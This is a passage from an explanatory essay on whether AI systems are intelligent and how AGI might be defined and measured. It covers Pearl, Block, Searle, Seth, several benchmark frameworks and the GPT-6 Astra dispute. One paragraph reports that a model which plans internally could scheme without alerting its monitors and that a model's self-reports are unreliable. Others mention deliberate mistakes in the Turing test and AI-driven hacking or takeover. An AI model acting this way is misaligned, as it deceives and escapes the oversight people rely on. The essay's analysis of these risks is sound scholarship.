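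Others think that people understand the world through causal models, and that prediction alone doesn't supply them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the best-known proponent of this view, distinguishes seeing from doing. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not make it rain. Someone who knows only how often rain follows a falling needle can forecast the weather but doesn't know what pushing the needle would do.

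Agüera y Arcas could answer that "pushing the needle will not cause rain" is itself a prediction. That is true, but if "prediction" includes causal reasoning, the claim that intelligence is prediction is less informative than it seemed. The more useful dispute is whether training on observations produces knowledge that also works for actions and new questions. Language models have some advantages here, because their training text includes reports of experiments and later training can show them the results of their own actions.

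Prediction also gives an agent no power until something acts on the predictions. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares add steering to their definition of intelligence. Later training supplies some steering ability by rewarding success.

### Failures on unfamiliar problems

If language models are parrots, they should fail on any problem that isn't closely similar to their training text. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 count against this prediction and a similar one by Landgrebe and Smith. If the models rely on heuristics, their failures should be patchier, with errors on some easy problems of a familiar kind, as Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic. Those who emphasise causal models expect a system to forecast well but fail when asked to apply its knowledge in a new way.

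Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the last of these predictions. They trained a model on simulated planets until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's law of gravity, but the predicted forces were badly wrong and implied different, nonsensical laws for different sets of solar systems. They also retrained Othello models to answer new questions about the board. These models tended to rely on which moves were legal next, which gives less information than the whole board.

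*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with planets to the model's design. The model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added noise during training, a similar model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also let it see only the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Prediction can therefore lead to a causal model, but accurate forecasts don't show that it has, since the model that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they hoped to find, while developers training a model on a less familiar subject would not.

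These were small models trained on one subject. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested leading reasoning models on new structures described in the prompt and found that the models represented the structures internally but used them imperfectly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples help models use such representations. Larger models and better prompts seem to reduce these failures but not eliminate them.

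Patchy failures offer limited protection against a system that can make many attempts. They also make testing less informative, because good results on one set of problems may not carry over to another. Asking a model how it reached its answer is not a reliable check, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition shows. Hanna and Ameisen add that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the people who monitor its output.

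Even a system with no understanding can do harm if people trust it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

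## Whether the right behaviour is enough for intelligence

Researchers can look inside a language model to find out how it produces its answers. Their findings bear on whether the model is intelligent only if intelligence depends on how those answers are produced. Some philosophers and scientists hold that a machine that behaves intelligently in enough situations is intelligent, however it works. Others think a machine could say and do all the right things without any intelligence.

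### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to pick out the person.

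Typing hides appearance and voice but lets the interrogator ask about poetry, chess, arithmetic or anything else. A machine that calculated too well would give itself away, so Turing expected it to make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer 100 too low. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the test for that reason, but he pointed out that this would not matter for a machine that passed. To the objection that a machine without feelings would not really be thinking, he answered that nobody can observe another person's feelings either, and that people normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

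Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, interrogators took it for the human 73 percent of the time, so they were right 27 percent of the time. Without that instruction, they took it for the human 36 percent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They were then right 64 percent of the time, which still fulfils Turing's prediction.

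The same experiments revealed a weakness in the test. ELIZA, a 1960s program that works mainly by spotting key words, passed as human 23 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a far more capable language model, passed only 21 percent of the time. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block gives an example of how ELIZA works. When a user types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program can reply by asking what else comes to mind about the user's father. Since ELIZA and GPT-4o scored about the same, the test can't be measuring the ability to solve problems. Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, thinks it increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. He says GPT-4.5 won by making the kind of mistakes that people make.

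### The case that current models are intelligent

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from behaviour that it does. Their case doesn't depend on a system fooling anyone. The four researchers work at the same university. Two are philosophers, and the others work on machine learning and linguistics. They start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

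They also list what general intelligence does not require. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, reports that a system need not be perfect, master every subject, work as a human brain does or surpass people. No individual human meets the demand for universal mastery either. The authors then sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
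- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the expert level. The proofs that AI systems produced that autumn are good evidence that these systems have since passed that level in mathematics. Most people never win an olympiad gold medal, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

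Chen and colleagues use an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If a student solves unfamiliar problems, explains a joke and answers follow-up questions sensibly, the best explanation is that she is intelligent, and we accept it without examining her brain. They argue that machines should be judged by the same standard, and conclude that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do.

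### Goals and bodies

One objection to this conclusion is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree that models do not form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as answering accurately but only when asked.

A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, replies that intelligence always serves some goal. The commenter argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to decide for itself what is worth doing, because it has to cope with new situations in which nobody has specified the goal. Another commenter points out that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. Companies also have a reason not to build models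 that develop unpredictable goals in use, so models may lack such goals because of product decisions rather than technical limits.

The point about subgoals seems right, and it is enough to show instrumental intelligence, though not that a model has final goals of its own. A general who wins a war brilliantly is no less intelligent because the government chose the war. Autonomy matters more for power than for intelligence, because an oracle's answers have no effect until someone acts on them.

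Another objection is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner objects that the usual argument is that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that it requires movement as such. Hawking had a body, and spent his childhood looking, touching and walking. His case shows that a mature thinker can do without most movement, but not that anyone could learn to think without a body. The alien is a better example, although most people would probably assume that it had a body too.

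Daniel Story, in the same discussion, says the authors are inconsistent because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias to require the human abilities that involve a body. Part of the answer is that we can measure a system against human abilities without requiring it to work the way humans do, just as we rate engines in horsepower without requiring them to work like horses. This answers the claim that a system must have a body in order to think, but not Story's objection, because controlling a body is itself something humans can do.

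The best reply is that motor control is not a cognitive task. Turing drew roughly the same line when he had his players type. This reply makes the definition consistent but narrower than "human-level intelligence" suggests. The evidence then supports a claim about tasks people can do through a screen. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

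### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on both blogs, raised a more basic objection. He argued that conversation, however good, cannot amount to intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could handle any typed conversation without being at all intelligent.

Block worked out this example in detail in 1981. The number of conversations two people could type in an hour is finite, though enormous, because words and time are limited. In the example, a team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

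The machine responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they aren't evidence of the copier's intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out some processes, such as looking up every reply, but doesn't think intelligence requires any particular process, including the human one. If Martians behaved as we do but their minds worked very differently, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

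Nobody could build the table. Block assumes, very roughly, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block argues that this doesn't matter, because if intelligence were by definition the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be impossible even in imagination, so one coherent example is enough to refute the definition.

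That seems correct, but it refutes only the definition. Chen and colleagues can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence instead, and then the size of the table matters a great deal. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators took for the human 56 percent of the time when it played a character, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. On Block's figures, an interrogator could open the conversation with any of about 2,500 times that many sentences. A model of that size can't store a reply to each of them, let alone to every continuation, so it must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage.

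Maudlin draws the opposite lesson. He thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. He adds that what we know about a speaker's origins should affect what we infer from their words. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people make convincing imitations. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so fluent writing from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same writing from a person.

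He is right about the evidence. But when behaviour is doubtful evidence of intelligence, the sensible response is to examine how the machine works inside, and his argument alone doesn't establish what we would find there. Block's own account suggests looking for general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. If engineers equip a machine with these, he says, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence isn't really the parents'. The planning and intermediate steps that researchers have found inside language models fit this description better than the look-up table does. So do proofs that nobody had written before, since the machine couldn't have been repeating someone else's work.

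### Whether a known mechanism explains intelligence away

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models alike for a different reason. He argues that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how people produce their behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Engineers, however, designed language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci considers this principle enough to explain what the models do without invoking intelligence. He thinks that establishing artificial general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

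But next-word prediction is only the task that developers set, which leaves open how a model does it. Natural selection likewise favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, but knowing that doesn't explain how a crow opens a nut. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

Vannacci's standard would also be impossible to meet. Suppose neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the activity of neurons. People would not stop being intelligent, because the explanation would describe how their intelligence works. Vannacci could answer that humans are intelligent by definition, as the original examples of the concept. But then a complete mechanical explanation is compatible with intelligence, so having one can't by itself count against a machine. An explanation would count against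 a machine if it revealed the wrong kind of mechanism, such as Block's look-up table.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that no program could explain understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are good answers.

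Searle does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He is arguing against "strong AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He doesn't object to "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought, as they simulate the weather. He thinks that real understanding comes from the brain's causal powers and that a program doesn't reproduce them.

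According to the systems reply, the man in the room is one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might still understand Chinese, and that the man would have no more access to its understanding than to the workings of his own visual system.

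The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands, although it doesn't prove that anything does. The picture of a man with a rule book also makes the program look far simpler than it would be. Llama 3.1 needs about 800 billion additions and multiplications for each word or fragment of a word that it produces. A man who did one calculation a second without stopping would take about 26,000 years to produce a single word or fragment. Most people's intuitions about what such a process could understand are probably unreliable.

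The robot reply is to put the program in control of a robot with cameras and arms, so that the program's symbol for a hamburger is reliably connected to hamburgers. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and he still wouldn't know what they meant. The systems reply works here too, because the man's ignorance doesn't show whether the whole robot understands. But anyone who relies on the robot reply concedes to Searle that a program cut off from the world might not understand anything.

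### Danger without understanding

The Chinese room argument assumes that the behaviour is right. *Chinese room argument* (Van Gulick, 1998) describes Searle as passing back responses that are "conversationally appropriate". The argument therefore can't show any limit on what a machine can say or do. If the questions were about chemistry or computer security, the answers would be just as useful to whoever received them, whether or not Searle understood them.

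Searle nevertheless thought that his view removed the danger. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, he accepted that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess. But he argued that a superintelligence that set out to destroy us from malice would need a real malicious motive, and that real motives require consciousness. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour.

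Most arguments about AI risk do not involve malice. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty code caused its software to make millions of trades. The software had no wish to harm the firm. The article also discusses Searle's claim that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess because it wasn't conscious of doing so. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard, about to be crushed by a robotic knight under Deep Blue's control, would care how well it chose its moves, not whether it was literally playing chess.

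Bostrom avoids the dispute. He describes his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience such as the taste of coffee. In a footnote, he also makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have what Searle would call true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something. Bostrom thinks it could, but considers the matter irrelevant to his book's concerns.

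Someone who shares Searle's doubts could make the stronger argument that a system may need consciousness to plan well or to understand other minds, in which case an unconscious machine would behave less capably. MIRI allows that this might be true, since nobody knows what consciousness does for people. But it is a prediction about behaviour, and a machine that planned well without consciousness would refute it. Searle can't derive this prediction from the Chinese room, because the room behaves perfectly without understanding Chinese.

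If we define intelligence so that it requires understanding or consciousness, machines may never have it. But intelligence would then no longer be what gives a system power, because a machine without it could invent, persuade and plan just as well. The argument for catastrophic risk would work just as well with "intelligence" replaced by "the ability to act as an intelligent agent would". That ability has to include speed, as Kenny Easwaran suggests in the Daily Nous discussion, since a room that took 26,000 years to produce a word would not be a threat.

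### Consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also separates intelligence from consciousness, and he thinks machines may well be intelligent without being conscious. He regards intelligence as mainly doing the right thing, and consciousness as having experiences. The two go together in humans, but he sees no reason to assume they always do, so a more intelligent machine need not be any closer to being conscious.

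Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. He accepts the theory that the brain works by prediction, and he thinks its most basic predictions are about the body, including its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. An animal makes these predictions to keep such quantities within survivable limits. On his view, moods and emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside, and other experiences build on them. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves from material they take in, which computers do not do. A computer can run the same program on different chips, whereas what a neuron does is hard to separate from what it is made of. Seth therefore thinks consciousness is unlikely in current kinds of AI, though less unlikely in machines that come to resemble living things.

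Functionalists disagree. They hold, as Putnam did in the 1960s, that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. This view differs from judging by behaviour alone. A functionalist can agree with Block that the look-up table has no mind, because nothing inside it plays the role of a belief or a desire.

Chalmers gave the best-known argument for applying functionalism to consciousness. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would have to vanish suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade away while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, and concludes that the person would stay conscious.

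Seth answers that such chips may be impossible. Besides passing on signals, neurons respond to chemicals around them, use energy and get rid of waste, and these processes affect when they fire. A chip that reproduced all of this might have to be something close to a living cell. The thought experiment therefore assumes much of what Seth disputes, that signalling can be separated from life. Functionalists can reply that he hasn't shown why waste removal should matter to experience rather than just keep the neuron working. Neither side has an experiment that would decide the question, since a machine's reports of its experiences might only copy what people have written about theirs.

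### Whether an AI can be wronged

Consciousness matters a great deal for ethics. Kicking a dog wrongs it, unlike kicking a football, because the dog suffers. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if people can wrong it and not merely damage it. If an AI system could suffer, its developers might wrong it by how they trained it, and a company that ran a million copies might wrong each of them. Some philosophers think having desires is enough to make something a moral patient, even without feelings, but most treat the capacity for experience as central.

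How much power a system has is a separate question from whether it can suffer. A mouse can suffer but can't take over a laboratory, which an AI system with no experiences might be able to do. Switching off such a system would wrong nobody. MIRI compares machines to bears. Hikers can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, and learning that it is would affect how they should treat it more than how they protect themselves from it.

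The two matters do become connected when people try to control an AI system. Confining a conscious system, altering its goals or deleting it might be wrong, or at least need a justification, even if it made people safer. Beliefs about consciousness can also affect how much influence a machine has, whether or not they are true. Someone who thinks that a system is suffering may hesitate to switch it off. People can start treating even a simple program as a person. Block recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the program he had written.

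## Intelligence as performance on human tasks

If the danger of a system depends on what it can do, someone still has to choose which abilities to count and how well the system must perform. Most definitions of AGI base both choices on people, so a system qualifies once it can do enough of what people do about as well as they do it. But the definitions differ in which tasks they count and which people they compare the system with, so the same system can qualify under one definition and not under another.

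### Paid work and levels of AGI

Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, one of the researchers who disputed OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra, told Information Age that this standard involves a value judgement, because wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward all affect which work has economic value. Care and ethical judgement count for little if nobody pays much for them. Whether a system qualifies as an AGI could also change even if the system stayed the same. If AI made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller share of economically valuable work, and excelling at it would count for less.

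OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", but Johnson asks which humans this means and what the AI would be smarter at. Profit is also a flawed test. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent.

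In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI, which separates depth from breadth. Depth is how well a system does a given task compared with people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of breadth as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A Competent AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert AGI at the 90th and a Virtuoso AGI at the 99th, while a Superhuman AGI outperforms everybody. AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso because it only plays Go. The framework placed the general systems of about 2024 at Emerging, the level below Competent.

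Comparing systems with skilled adults makes the levels much harder to reach. Most people can't draft a contract, so a system could easily beat the median adult at it and still be far worse than the median lawyer.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five grades of generality instead. This seems an improvement, because a system that does 40 percent of human tasks well is much broader than AlphaGo but isn't general in the way a person is.

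### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They base their scoring on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and base their ten domains on the rest.

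Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI:

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | What happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
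| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a list of digits in mind and updating it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining a new story or procedure | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
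| Speed | Drawing circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used scores from their original table.

The pattern in the table has probably changed less than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but couldn't retain anything new from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged". It is unusual in people. Someone who could pass every test of algebra and calculus but remembered nothing from yesterday would have a serious brain injury.

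A score of 100 is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires mastery of everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from having a college degree. Many well-educated adults therefore wouldn't qualify as AGI, including a historian who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly whom machines are compared with, but points out that it doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough or whether a system must also act on its own initiative.

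### Averages, zeros and weakest points

Giving each ability equal weight is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90 percent on speed would get nine points toward its total even if it could store no memories. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing a system's whole profile alongside it.

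Suppose a system scores 100 percent in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Its average is (9 × 100 + 0)/10 = 90 percent, which looks close to AGI. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the whole result zero. The minimum, which is just the lowest of the ten scores, is also zero. The three measures respond very differently if the system's memory improves:

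| Memory storage | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against using the average because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses that would cripple a person. Fourati's own measure combines the average, the geometric mean and stricter alternatives, and scores GPT-4 at 7 percent and GPT-5 at 24 percent. The objection to the average is reasonable, but the geometric mean is overly sensitive to small changes near zero. As the table shows, going from no memory to almost none adds 63 points. GPT-5's profile contains a zero, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16 percent because the calculation replaces the zero with one millionth. Using one billionth would have given about 8 percent.

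The best measure for an employer depends on whether the work can be split into separate tasks. A firm that wants to replace a whole employee should look at the system's weakest abilities among those the job requires, because a system that writes well but forgets every client overnight would be of little use. A firm that can hand over separate tasks, such as checking invoices, can use the system for what it does well and give the rest to someone else. The average is a rough guide to how many tasks the firm might be able to hand over.

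None of the three scores measures how dangerous a system is. A harmful project requires only some of the ten abilities, and the weakest of those limits what the system can do. Breaking into a computer network takes reasoning, knowledge of software and some way to keep track of progress, but not hearing. A system that can't process sound has a minimum and a geometric mean of zero, but it could be an excellent hacker.

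Developers often make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. They are probably right that such methods are expensive and work badly for projects that last weeks. But a cyberattack does no less harm if the model carrying it out relies on notes stored in a file.

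### Profiles instead of one score

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at DeepMind in March 2026 has no total score. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowing and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they don't treat mathematics and literacy as separate faculties, and they propose measuring speed across all ten.

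An evaluator would give the system a wide range of private tests for each of the ten faculties, so that it couldn't have seen the answers in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education would then take the same tests under the same conditions. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work.

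That is more demanding than being an average person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024). People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the true proportion is higher, but most people would still not be above the median in all ten.

Tools complicate any such comparison. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. But a system that looks up the date of a battle hasn't shown that it remembers the date. They suggest that the human participants should at least get the same tools.

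The framework is mainly a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. When Burnell and colleagues released it, they announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that had the fewest good ones: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

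### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman called it a "generational leap" and suggested that it might mark the arrival of AGI. Fried reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman stressed that Astra could operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. In one demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

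Four days later, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had already declared this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. His company had an obvious interest in the claim. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 on the way. That interest is a reason to want better evidence than Huang's word, but not to think he was wrong.

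The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. They include Turing's imitation game, the Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Employment Test, in which it must qualify for ordinary human jobs. The only evidence on Turing's game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra for several other kinds of ability.

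The results that did exist were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty, but few people who could solve 97 percent of the mathematics problems would find the software tasks harder. AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A stronger internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra wrote it in a form that a computer could check.

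Brockman also pointed to Astra's very high score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but the organisation that runs the test said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

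In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, welcomed evidence that Astra built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games it played, an ability he had long argued AI needed. But he cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust it was. He expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had been able to try the model early.

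Marcus challenged Astra to attempt ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They divided the tasks by the kind of person who can do them:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write engaging obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
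- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check.

If AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. Judges may allow some tailoring for each task, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but not ten completely separate systems. The tasks involve no physical work, because Marcus and Brundage didn't want the bet to depend on progress in robotics.

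Almost no human would meet the threshold of eight tasks out of ten, because someone who managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two from the last group. A commenter on the bet similarly argued that Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries go well beyond AGI and towards superintelligence. Failure would therefore not show that a system lacks the general intelligence of an ordinary adult.

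On the day of Astra's release, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, in a form that a program could check. Converting proofs into that form therefore looks achievable, although the judges would want 20 out of 20 papers converted, from different areas of mathematics. The proof is also a strong candidate for a discovery of the highest calibre, but the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and Levent Alpöge's guidance may disqualify it.

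Much of the September dispute was about which standard to apply. Walsh's remark that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do is an objection only if AGI requires competence at everything, as it does for Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI's charter requires competence only at most valuable work, so a few such failures wouldn't matter. The comment in *Nature* that credited current models with general intelligence used an even looser standard. Johnson's complaint is harder to answer, because Brockman and Huang never said which standard they meant. Good scores on mathematics and software tests couldn't establish AGI under the Hendrycks definition, for instance, because those tests don't measure hearing or long-term memory.

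### Dangerous before AGI, or in ways people are not

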